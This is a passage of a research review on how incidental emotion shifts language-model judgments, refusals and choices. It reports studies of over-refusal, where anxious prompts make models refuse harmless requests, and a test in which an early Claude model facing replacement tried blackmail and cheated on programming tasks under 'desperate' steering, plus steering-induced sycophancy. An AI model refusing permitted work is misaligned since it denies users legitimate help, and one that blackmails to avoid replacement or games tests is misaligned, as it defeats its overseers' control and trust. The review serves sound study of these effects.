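No emotion had a consistent effect on the score. In the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, happy people improved quickly in the early draws, and sad people more gradually.

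This null result does not rule out a moderate effect. If the games in each condition are separate samples, comparing 18 games with 18 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.93 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/18)). That is more than eight times the pooled effect of disgust on people's moral judgments.

Ho and colleagues found that, among agents that kept notes, those in the anger condition tended to recover less after drawing mostly from the bad decks in the first 20 draws. The researchers interpret this as reduced sensitivity to penalties, but they inferred it from the relationship between scores in the first 20 draws and the next 20. The pattern was statistically significant only for GPT-oss-20b.

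Anger also changed how many decks some agents tried in their first ten draws. With the simplest kind of agent, it reduced the number for two Qwen models (d = −0.85 and −0.87), but the estimates for GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B were in the opposite direction (d = 0.33 and 0.56). Anger led Qwen2.5-7B to begin its first run of three draws from one deck about 11 draws earlier (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003), while GPT-oss-20b began its first run later. These changes did not reliably affect how well the agents did in draws 21 to 40.

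Ho and colleagues' reason for focusing on anger did not depend on these results. They chose it as their main emotion because it produced strong and consistent ratings in the manipulation check. They seem to have run the narrower analyses later, since they write that they did so because no general pattern had appeared.

Four models, three kinds of agent and three measures (exploration, early commitment to a deck and the later score) give 36 comparisons for anger alone. If anger had no effect, about two of them would still be significant at the 5% level. The result for Qwen2.5-7B's early commitment (p = 0.0003) would remain significant after Holm's correction for 36 tests, because its p-value is below 0.05/36, or 0.0014, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two reductions in exploration probably would not remain significant, and they need to be tested in a new set of games.

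Even the strongest result may not be due to anger, because the neutral agents were given no scene to imagine. Any vivid story might have made Qwen2.5-7B settle sooner.

### Strategic games and a meaningless direction

Lin and colleagues tested 23 small models on games in which the best choice depends on what others do, and included a control that most studies of emotion and choice lack. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The scenarios came from the board game Diplomacy, the computer game StarCraft II and everyday jobs.

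They steered the models towards six emotions, using directions learned from people's descriptions of emotional events. They also steered them in a random direction with no emotional meaning. For each choice, y₀ is the answer without steering, y₁ is the answer with steering, and R is the range of possible answers. The two main measures were:

size of change = average of |y₁ − y₀| / R

expected change = average of h × (y₁ − y₀) / R

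Here h is +1 or −1 according to the direction that research on people predicts, and 0 where there is no predicted direction. Averaging the published figures over the 23 models gives these results:

| Steering | Size of change | Change in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, no step-by-step reasoning | 22.5% | 2.8% |
| Random, no step-by-step reasoning | 22.8% | −0.2% |
| Emotion, with step-by-step reasoning | 25.6% | 3.0% |
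| Random, with step-by-step reasoning | 26.3% | 0.3% |

The random direction changed choices as much as the emotional ones. Most of the change seems to come from disturbing the model's activations, whatever the direction. Without this control, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole shift, a quarter of the possible range, to emotion.

Emotion still had some effect of its own. The emotion directions moved choices the expected way by about 3% of the range on average, while the random direction barely moved them. This average may understate the effect, because real changes in the opposite direction lower it. The effect also varied widely between models and games. It reached about 34% for one model deciding whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game, but was close to zero for the Gemma models.

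Reasoning made the change larger in 18 of the 23 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an emotional bias more chances to build up. However, the effect of the random direction grew by a similar amount, so reasoning may have made these models more sensitive to any disturbance.

The manipulation check leaves some doubt about whether steering worked for every emotion. For the check, Lin and colleagues steered one layer of the Qwen2.5 models at a time and tested whether the intended emotion became the model's most likely description of its own state. At a strength of 1, within the range used in the games, anger succeeded at 20 of 88 layers, but fear and sadness succeeded at none. In the games they steered a third of the layers together, which could have worked better, but the check doesn't show that it did.

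### Planning, deciding and acting

An agent's final action may not show where an emotion had its effect. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) divided an agent into a planner, a decider that checked plans and chose between answers, and an executor that used tools. They then steered the agent along three emotional scales, each from −10 to 10: pleasantness, agitation and sense of control.

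The planner produced 33.2% more workable plans at a slightly unpleasant setting of −3 than at neutral. The decider's requests for new plans fell by 23.2% at a pleasantness of +6 and by 46.0% at an agitation of +3. The executor changed least, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the objective nature of tool use.

For whole tasks, success was highest at slightly unpleasant, slightly agitated and fairly confident settings, with gains over neutral of 16.0%, 16.7% and 28.0% respectively. The best setting often differed between stages, so measuring only the plans would not show how the task would turn out.

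These gains are probably overstated, because Sun and colleagues compared the neutral setting with whichever setting worked best, and the best of several settings will often beat neutral by chance. On a logic test, replacing the emotional features with random ones reduced the variation in results by 70.9%, which supports their method, but they did not run this check on the agent.

Steering also acts on the model at every step, whereas an agent reads an upsetting email once and then moves on to other text. The division into stages would still be useful in a test with real text. Suppose an agent that pays bills opens a furious email about a neighbour's hedge, followed by an ordinary invoice. If the experimenter records only whether the agent pays, the email may seem to have no effect. But the agent might still have planned an unnecessary fraud check or asked a manager for approval, either of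 which would delay the payment.

### Judging danger

The closest evidence on risk estimates comes from photographs of earthquake damage. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, used a model that reads images and text to label buildings green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. The model used red far too rarely, giving that label to only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and to none of the other 28.

Zhou found a fear direction in the model using emotional scenes that showed no structural damage, then added it while the model assessed the buildings. The model now gave red labels to 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but also to 10 of the 28 other buildings. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect. When Zhou subtracted the fear direction, the model gave no red labels.

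Two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separate caution from skill. H is the share of unsafe buildings labelled red, F is the share of other buildings labelled red, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

With fear added, c fell from 1.35 to −0.16, meaning the model needed much less evidence before using red to declare a building unsafe. Its d′ also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03, meaning it was somewhat worse at telling unsafe buildings from the rest.

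The change was still useful here because the model had been missing most of the unsafe buildings, and missing one can lead to deaths. An irrelevant influence can offset an existing error by luck. In a model that already used red at the right threshold, the same fear would mainly add false alarms.

Adding fear only while the model described the photographs, before it reached its verdict, produced 94.4% of the full effect. Experimenters studying how emotion changes a risk estimate should therefore examine the model's description of the evidence as well as its final answer.

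This experiment resembles the one by Johnson and Tversky, in which a story about one tragic death raised people's estimates of unrelated risks. But Zhou changed the model's activations instead of giving it a story, and asked for a label instead of a probability. No published study appears to have asked a language model for the probability of a disease, an accident or a fraud after giving it an unrelated distressing text. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported on a questionnaire, and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its original level. The study did not ask GPT-4 for risk estimates after the stories.

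### A test of stated probabilities

An experimenter could copy Johnson and Tversky's design quite closely. The model would first correct the spelling in a short account of a fatal house fire, or in a neutral control about repainting a house. It would then estimate the chance that a flat with old wiring will catch fire this year, that a described patient has leukaemia, or that a particular invoice is fraudulent. Specific cases are better than national death rates, which the model may have memorised. Neither account should contain numbers, because the model's estimates might move towards them.

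A rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 27% differ in percentage points but are similar changes in the model's judgment. In log-odds, the first is a shift of 0.42 and the second a shift of 0.39.

As in the original experiment, the main question is whether the estimates for leukaemia and fraud rise as much as the estimate for the flat. A second story, about a driver who deliberately damaged a parked car, would test whether anger lowers estimates while fear raises them, as Lerner and Keltner found in people. If both stories raise every estimate, the model is responding to unpleasantness in general.

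An experimenter could use the same stories to test an agent, putting each one in a file that the agent has to open before it handles a set of invoices, some of them fraudulent. Recording which invoices the agent pays would give H and F, which would show whether the story made the agent more suspicious or just worse at spotting fraud.

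## Refusal decisions

A model decides whether to help by judging the risk of a request. It can wrongly refuse a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, or answer a harmful one. An anxious remark unrelated to the request might push the model toward either refusing or helping.

### Two error rates

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered / all harmful requests

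Refusing every request would bring a model's rate of harmful compliance to zero, and answering every request would do the same for its over-refusal rate.

How often a model refuses harmless requests also barely predicts how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. So if an anxious sentence makes a model refuse more harmless requests, the model may be no safer.

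Harmful compliance is harder to measure than over-refusal. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two model judges label the replies, the over-refusal rates were similar but the harmful compliance rates were quite different.

### Sympathy without an answer

Suppose an anxious user asks for a recipe in metric units and the model replies, "That sounds exhausting. I'm here for you." The reply is kind but doesn't include the recipe. A program that detects refusals by searching for "I can't help" would still count it as a success.

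*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) classifies a reply by what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and don't give one. It labels empathy separately, so a warm reply that lacks an answer does not count as an answer. *EmoRSS* borrows both ideas and sorts replies into direct answers, empathetic answers, empathetic deflections and refusals. Only the first two count as doing the task.

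Counting "pivots" separately from refusals can change a comparison between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for 100,000 prompts from real users. Beam refused 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3%. If pivots also leave the request undone, the failure rates are closer, at 3.4% and 4.8%.

### An anxious sentence before the request

The main evidence on irrelevant emotion and refusal is the October 2026 study *EmoRSS*. It used 512 requests, half harmless and half harmful, from four public safety benchmarks. Each request was presented once after a calm first-person sentence and once after an anxious one, so the baseline is the request with a calm sentence, not the request alone. The researchers developed their method on half of the requests and tested it on the rest, which included 128 harmless ones.

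In one pair of prompts, the user asks how to construct "a compelling fictional narrative that may resemble a deception". When the prompt opened calmly, Llama-3.1-8B gave advice on misdirection and consistent tone. When it opened with "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed", the model declined to help and suggested a mental health professional.

The study measures the effect before the model has written anything, using the first-token refusal margin:

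M(x) = log Σ exp(g_t(x)) over refusal words − log Σ exp(g_t(x)) over compliance words

Here x is the prompt and g_t(x) is the model's raw score for starting its reply with word t. The sets of refusal words and compliance words are fixed beforehand and equal in size. M is the log-odds of opening with a refusal word rather than a compliance word, so adding 1 to M multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Model | Change in margin | Harmless requests refused, calm → anxious | Harmful requests answered, calm → anxious |
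|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.73 | 17.19% → 21.35% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.23 | 6.25% → 22.91% | 1.56% → 0.52% |

The anxious sentence roughly doubled the odds of a refusal opening for Llama and multiplied them by 25 for Qwen. Most replies still didn't change, because a request with refusal odds of 1 to 1,000 is unlikely to be refused even after a 25-fold increase. The odds of a refusal opening could also rise without more refusals. A reply that begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" may go on to do the task, so the complete replies are better evidence of refusal than their openings.

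The two models did not shift consistently towards refusing harmful requests. Both already refused nearly all of them, which left almost no room for improvement. *EmoRSS* reviews other studies which report that emotional framing can raise compliance with harmful requests.

### How firm the two results are

The published refusal rates weight three benchmarks equally, although one supplied 64 of the 128 harmless test requests and the others 32 each. Converting each benchmark's rates back into counts gives 25 refusals for Llama and 27 for Qwen after the anxious sentence. Applying the calm rates to 128 requests gives about 22 for Llama and 8 for Qwen, so refusals rose by about 3 for Llama and 19 for Qwen. Multiplying the published rises by 128 gives slightly higher figures, 5 and 21.

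Llama's result could easily be chance. Even if five requests changed from answered to refused and none changed back, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. Small disturbances can also move the rate this much. In *SafeStart* (2026), rerunning unchanged models on 472 harmful requests moved the share of harmful replies by up to 2.75 points, and results on 128 requests would normally vary more. In *EmoRSS*, nudging Llama's activations in a random direction lowered its refusal rate on calm requests by 5.73 points, a larger change than the anxious sentence caused.

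Qwen's result is much firmer. Even in the least favourable case, where all 8 requests it refused in the calm version became answers and 27 others became refusals, p would be about 0.002. Random nudges moved Qwen's refusals by about 3 points at most, while the anxious sentence moved them by nearly 17.

It is less certain how much Qwen's refusals rose than that they rose. When the researchers sorted the replies to the 128 anxious requests by hand, they found only 18 that failed to do the task, including deflections. At least nine of the 27 "refusals" must therefore have contained an answer. If the 8 calm refusals were all genuine, the true rise would be closer to 10 requests than 19. Llama had more failures (30) than refusals (25), as one would expect if some replies offered only sympathy.

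"I feel calm" is not quite a neutral baseline for the anxious openings, because it may reassure a model that the user is in no danger. Some of the gap in refusals could come from calm sentences lowering them instead of anxious ones raising them. A third opening, such as "I'm typing this on the train", would separate the two effects.

The harmless requests also sound risky, since the benchmarks test whether models overreact. When the user was calm, Qwen wrote a story about a character who uses heroin, but it refused when the user felt "powerful anxiety". Most people would call the refusal excessive, but a careful writer might wonder whether the anxiety and the heroin were connected. The emotion is more clearly incidental when the request is about a computer process.

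### What reduced the refusals

*EmoRSS* compares six remedies on the anxious requests. One is a plain instruction meant to reduce over-refusal. MDA and SCANS alter activations linked to refusal, SelfCD and AdaCD adjust next-word probabilities, and the sixth is the study's own correction.

| Remedy | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
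|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.35% | 0.00% | 22.91% | 0.52% |
| Plain instruction | 15.10% | 2.60% | 41.15% | 0.52% |
| MDA | 26.05% | 3.65% | 11.46% | 2.08% |
| SCANS | 10.93% | 4.69% | 15.63% | 3.13% |
| SelfCD | 4.69% | 31.77% | 2.60% | 18.23% |
| AdaCD | 8.33% | 4.69% | 10.94% | 1.04% |
| EmoRSS correction | 7.29% | 0.00% | 7.29% | 2.08% |

SelfCD would win if over-refusal were the only measure, but it made Llama answer almost a third of the harmful requests.

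The plain instruction is the remedy most developers would try first. It doubled Qwen's refusals, from 27 requests to 54. With Llama, it prevented only about five refusals, and the model answered three more harmful requests. An instruction about unnecessary refusals may increase a model's attention to the dangers it is meant to play down, though the study did not test that explanation. Developers who add such a line should measure again how often their model refuses unnecessarily and how often it answers harmful requests.

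The study's own correction starts from calm requests. The researchers find the layer of the model where a simple classifier best predicts whether a refusal is coming, then pick the 32 internal features most closely aligned with refusal. They average how far those features move when the calm sentence becomes an anxious one. The result is a vector v, which they subtract from the activations h just before the model writes its first word:

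h′ = h − ρ × v

With ρ = 1, the correction subtracts the average shift without rescaling it. This reduced over-refusal by 2.60 points for Llama and 4.94 for Qwen. A random change of equal size reduced it by 1.82 points in both models, so the reduction specific to these features was small, especially for Llama.

Reaching a refusal rate of 7.29% took ρ = 20 for Llama and ρ = 10 for Qwen. Llama refused 17.19% of the same requests from calm users, so at ρ = 20 the correction also removed refusals that anxiety had not caused. This makes the model less inclined to refuse in general, which may be useful but is different from cancelling the effect of anxiety.

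Qwen also did worse on two measures. It answered about four of the 128 harmful requests instead of one, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Llama did not do worse on either. The number of requests fulfilled rose from 98 to 112 for Llama and from 110 to 119 for Qwen, but 18 of Qwen's 61 empathetic answers became plain ones.

### Biographies and grammar

Both models in *EmoRSS* are small. The closest evidence on stronger models concerns a health disclosure, not a mood. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents 176 harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when given no information about the user and 38.1% when given a few bland sentences about the user's job and hobbies. Adding "I have a mental health condition" raised the rate to 46.0%.

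Without the bland biography as a control, the disclosure would have seemed to add 18 points, but the job and hobbies accounted for more than half of that. The remaining 8 points were not significant after correction for the eight models tested (adjusted p = 0.10), and no other model showed a reliable increase from the disclosure.

Grammar alone can change refusal rates by more than this. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) study grammatical mood (whether a sentence is a command, a question or a statement), not emotion. They took 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and rewrote each in seven other forms with the same meaning. The small model Gemma-2 2B refused 30% of them as statements, 25% as commands, 16% or 17% as ordinary questions, and 8% as passive questions or conditional sentences.

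The form of the sentence seems to be a cause of refusals. When Klerings and colleagues strengthened an internal feature associated with commands, the model refused 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form. They trace the problem to training data, in which most of the prompts they examined end in a command.

People who are upset rarely phrase a request as a command. "Write a story about a bank robbery" might become "I'm so anxious, and I was hoping for a story about a bank robbery". If the model refuses the second version more often, the cause may be either the anxiety or the change from command to statement. The control should be "I'm quite busy, and I was hoping for a story about a bank robbery", which differs from the anxious version only in the feeling. *EmoRSS* largely avoids the problem by keeping the request word for word the same.

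Klerings and colleagues also tried 60 everyday commands on three models, which refused at most 1% of them. Qwen's 17-point rise therefore doesn't imply a similar rise for everyday requests such as converting a recipe. Anxiety is more likely to matter for questions about medicines, crime or weapons in fiction, where the model was already close to refusing.

### When distress should make a model more careful

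Let p be the chance that an answer contributes to harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of answering. Withholding the answer makes sense roughly when

p × H > B

A user's distress is incidental to a refusal decision if it doesn't change the benefit of answering, the probability that answering leads to harm, or the size of that harm. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the harm is 1,000. If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.1, which is less than the benefit, so the model should answer. If the user's distress raises the probability to 1 in 100, the expected harm is 10, which exceeds the benefit, so the model should not answer. For a recipe request, the probability of harm stays near zero however the user feels.

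A user's emotional state can change the appropriate response to a request, even if the user never mentions danger. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who has just lost a job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. The question is harmless from a tourist, but the appropriate reply to this user withholds the list. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then named several bridges. A test that treated every distress signal as irrelevant would count that reply as empathetic and therefore successful.

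Current models respond far more consistently when the danger is explicit. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. All 17 recommended outside help after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, nearly always in the first reply. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals. The scripts did not test hints like the one about bridges, which a model has to interpret.

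The opposite failure is to treat any unhappy user as an emergency. Nepal and colleagues cite an argument that safety training can lead chatbots to insert crisis resources where they don't belong, and Llama's response to the question about fiction looks like an example. A model can often be both cautious and helpful. Llama could have given the writing advice and then asked how the user was. If someone anxiously asks about the safe dose of a sleeping pill, a model can state the maximum dose, add a warning and ask why they want to know.

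A scorer needs to know about the distress to judge whether withholding was right. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators who knew a user's circumstances rated replies as less safe than evaluators who did not, particularly for highly vulnerable users. That knowledge can also bias a scorer, so it is better to use two. One sees the whole conversation, and the other sees only the request and the reply and records whether the reply did the task.

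An experimenter can test whether distress makes a model more cautious only when the distress changes the risk of a request. Each request needs two versions, one with a distressed opening and one with a neutral opening. Distress should change the risk in half of the requests, such as questions about doses, but not in the rest, such as questions about fiction.

selectivity = rise in withheld answers where distress matters − rise where it does not

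A model with good judgment would have a clearly positive score and almost no rise in withheld answers to harmless requests, while a model that refuses anyone who sounds upset would score near zero. If 6% of harmless requests changed from answered to withheld and 2% changed the other way, detecting a rise as small as Llama's 4 points would take about 380 harmless requests, three times as many as *EmoRSS* used.

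## How emotional text reaches a verdict, and what weakens its effect

An anxious sentence made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests, and an unpleasant story changed Qwen3-4B's moral choices. Those experiments compared only inputs and outputs, so they don't show how the text had its effect, which matters for choosing a remedy. If a model carries something like a mood through a conversation, a calming passage or a long gap might weaken it. If the model instead draws on the emotional text again as it writes each word, removing the text is more likely to work.

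### Emotion vectors in Claude

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction in the space of activations can correspond to a concept, and researchers can measure how strongly a passage activates it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

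They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "spiteful". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories could not use the word or its direct synonyms, so they had to convey the feeling through actions, thoughts and circumstances. The researchers then averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

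v(e) = average activation in stories about e − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in unemotional conversations, because these had affected the measurements for reasons unrelated to emotion.

Claude's vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reports feeling "really great" after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector is more active in the late layers at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. The main axis along which the vectors differ also correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar axis in two small open models, Apertus-8B (r = 0.76) and Gemma-4-E4B (r = 0.83).

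To test whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, using all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. They then added a vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been winning half of its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

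The vectors therefore affect the model's choices as well as recording what it has read. But the researchers attached the emotion to the options themselves, so it is more like integral emotion than a passing mood. An irrelevant mood would affect both options and might not change the choice between them.

Weaker steering also changed more serious behaviour, including blackmail and cheating. In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that another system was about to replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it tried blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a tenth of the strength used in the preference test raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with no honest solution, "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and in one case its reasoning showed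 no emotion.

The results on sycophancy are most relevant to personal advice. In eight test messages expressing moods from nervousness to boredom, activation of the "loving" vector rose just before Claude's reply. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made replies more sycophantic, and subtracting them made replies harsher. This could be how a user's distress leads to lenient advice, although the experiment steered the model directly and did not vary the user's distress.

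### Recall instead of a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how far emotion carries forward in a prompt. A user said that a ten-year marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then, in identical words, that the couple were throwing a big anniversary party. In the early layers, the activations at the words about the party barely differed between the two versions. In the late layers, the "happy" vector remained somewhat more active after "good" than after "hard", especially just before the reply.

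Emotional text can thus affect how a model processes later words, even when those words are the same in both versions. But the emotion was relevant in this case, because a party means something different for a couple in trouble, and a friend giving advice would keep that in mind. The result does not show that "really hard" would also affect how a model processes an unrelated request, such as converting a recipe to metric units.

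Sofroniew and colleagues looked for lasting emotional states in Claude, like the sadness that stays with a person after terrible news even while they read something cheerful, but did not find any. Their emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. When a text described two people with different emotions and later returned to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's stayed low.

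They also trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion continuously, even while the character was talking about something else. On neutral topics, it picked the right emotion out of 15 about 39% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the dialogues written to train it.

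The failed search does not rule out a mood stored in a form that these methods miss. But a model can behave consistently without a stored mood, because attention lets it use stored activations from any earlier token when it produces the next one. It could retrieve the grief in Ruth's account when it marks Tom's essay. If it did so for every word of its comments, it would appear from the outside to have a lasting mood.

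Zhang and Zhong (2025) report an apparently conflicting result in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. They trained small classifiers on the activations of Qwen3 and Llama models, and could still detect the initial emotional tone hundreds of tokens later. Both findings could be right, since repeated recall would also leave a detectable trace. Detecting the tone also doesn't show that the models use it.

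If Ruth's account changes Tom's mark by creating a lasting mood, the effect should reach whatever comes next and fade with distance. If it works through recall, relevance should matter more than distance. The model is then unlikely to retrieve Ruth's grief when marking an essay about canals, even if her account comes immediately before, but might retrieve it from thousands of words back when marking an essay on mourning customs. An experimenter could test this by placing the account, or its neutral control, either directly before the essay or 5,000 words earlier, and using essays on both subjects. If recall is the cause, the model should also still associate the grief with Ruth, so mistakes should be most likely when it is unclear who wrote what.

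Irrelevant text can also move an answer without any retrieved emotion. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens through competition for attention, which would explain the straight-line relation they found between a model's margins with and without an unrelated passage. Attention shares always add up to 1. If the original material has a total attention weight of Z₀ and the added passage has Z₁, the original material keeps the share

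λ = Z₀ / (Z₀ + Z₁)

and the new margin is roughly

m₁ ≈ λ·m₀ + (1 − λ)·p

Here m₀ is the margin without the passage, and p is the margin towards which the passage pushes the answer. Suppose Z₀ is 9, Z₁ is 1 and p is −1. A margin of 2 then falls to 1.7. If a more gripping passage drew twice as much attention, the margin would fall to about 1.45, even with the same p. A passage about a bereavement could therefore shift a verdict more than one about a house move simply by attracting more attention. Wang and colleagues offer the formula as a first approximation and do not claim to have established the cause.

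### Pleasantness, agitation and the word "sorry"

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, propose a more direct route from emotion to refusal. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled text samples and asked each model to rate the emotions for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (agitation). They then found the two directions in the model's activations that best matched those ratings. These directions are the axes of a plane on which each emotion has a position.

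The valence axis is better established than the arousal axis. For 44,728 English words, positions on Llama-3.1-8B's valence axis correlated with people's ratings at 0.71, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.23. Sun, Yan and colleagues point out that arousal depends heavily on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

Steering along the arousal axis nevertheless affected refusals more consistently. Llama normally refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Raising arousal at a strength of 0.30 reduced the refusal rate to 59.5%, and lowering arousal by the same amount increased it to 93.5%. Steering along random directions made almost no difference. Raising arousal also increased how often the model agreed with a user's stated political opinion, from 78% to 84%.

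The most extreme figures should be read with more caution. Llama refused only 5% of the harmful requests at a steering strength of 0.45, but between 29% and 71% of outputs under arousal steering at that strength were no longer normal text. Qwen models needed about seven times as much steering as Llama for comparable effects.

Sun, Yan and colleagues call their explanation lexical mediation. Refusals and helpful replies tend to start with different words. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and none of its helpful replies, while 19.1% of the helpful replies contained the marker "Here". The refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, calm part of the plane, and the helpful words towards the pleasant part. Moving the model across the plane therefore directly changes the odds of these opening words, and the rest of the reply follows from them.

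To test this, the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words at their values for the first word of the reply, so the model could not update them as it wrote. The refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

The test shows that refusing depends on these words, but it is weaker evidence that emotion affects refusals through them. With the words frozen, steering the model toward slightly lower arousal still raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0%, a larger rise than in the normal model (86.5% to 90.0%). The steering may still have acted through the words, because the frozen scores came from a first word that it had already affected.

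Lexical mediation must also explain why anxious users get more refusals. Anxiety is unpleasant, which should favour refusal words, but also agitated, which should favour helpful ones. In *EmoRSS*, an anxious sentence raised the odds that a response would open with a refusal in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two of the models that Sun, Yan and colleagues steered. The unpleasantness may have outweighed the agitation, or the sentence may have worked in some other way. Measuring where the anxious sentences fall on the two axes would help settle this.

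### Telling the explanations apart

Emotion might change how a model assesses the case, or just make certain words more likely. Both could happen at once, since an emotion vector could move the model across the valence-arousal plane. Changing the answer format can separate the two effects.

For essays, the experimenter could reverse the marking scale in half of the runs, so that 0 is the best mark and 100 the worst. Let N be the shift on the normal scale and R the shift on the reversed one. Then

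change in assessed quality = (N − R) / 2

pull towards high or low numbers = (N + R) / 2

Suppose the text about Ruth's bereavement lowers Tom's mark by 4 points on the normal scale and raises it by 2 on the reversed scale, where lower marks are better. The text has then lowered the model's assessment of the essay by 3 points and separately lowered the mark by 1 point on both scales. If the mark fell by 4 on both scales, the text would have changed only the numbers and not the model's assessment of the essay.

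For refusals, the model could answer K to help and M to decline, with the letters swapped in half of the runs. The effect of emotional text should then persist if it changes the model's assessment of risk, but disappear if it works only through words like "sorry".

The blackmail and programming results suggest that steering does more than change the odds of particular words. Cheating on a programming task takes many steps, and a slight preference for certain opening words would not obviously produce them. Sun, Yan and colleagues accept that steering may also affect planning or attention.

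### How far ordinary text moves a vector

Steering experiments show how an internal direction can affect a model when a researcher manipulates it, but not whether mentioning an unrelated bereavement activates that direction strongly enough to matter. Strong steering can also put a model into states that ordinary text may never produce. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model stayed fluent when steered towards joy but produced garbled profanity when steered towards anger.

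Emotional text moves activations along the axes to some extent. Sun, Yan and colleagues put negative emotional phrases in front of requests, and all of them moved Llama's activations towards unpleasantness and calm. The phrase with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. These phrases came from research on emotional appeals meant to influence how a model does its task, so they are closer to instructions than to an unrelated story. Matched neutral phrases would show how much of the increase in refusals came from the emotion.

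*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found that an emotional sentence before a question rarely changed a model's accuracy much. Results varied most on tasks that involve other people's beliefs and intentions, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. An irrelevant emotion may therefore affect a moral verdict more than an arithmetic answer.

An experimenter can connect steering to ordinary text by measuring how far the text moves the model's activations along the steering vector. Suppose steering towards sadness at a strength of 0.05 lowers marks by 2 points. If Ruth's account moves the activations only 0.002 further than its neutral control does, just before the model gives the mark, a proportional effect would be 0.08 points, far too small to explain a six-point loss. The experimenter can also subtract the extra 0.002 and see whether the shift in marks disappears. *EmoRSS*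 tried something similar for refusals, with only slightly more effect than a random change.

### A discounting test for models

People often stop relying on an irrelevant mood once they notice its source. An experimenter can test for similar behaviour in a model without assuming that the model feels anything.

The test pairs both versions of Ruth's piece, sad and neutral, with the same set of lines added before Tom's essay. One line names the source of any feeling but gives no instruction. Another tells the model to ignore the piece. A third asks for reasons before the mark, like the accountability that made angry people judge more carefully. A plain line about Ruth, with no useful content, controls for the effect of adding any sentence about her. The marks in this table are invented.

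| Line added before Tom's essay | After neutral piece | After sad piece | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| "Ruth's piece was the first item today." | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| "Any feelings in Ruth's piece are about her own family." | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| "Ignore Ruth's piece when you mark this essay." | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| "List the essay's strengths and weaknesses before the mark." | 71 | 67 | −4 |

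The effect of each line on the bias is

change in shift = shift with the line − shift with the plain line

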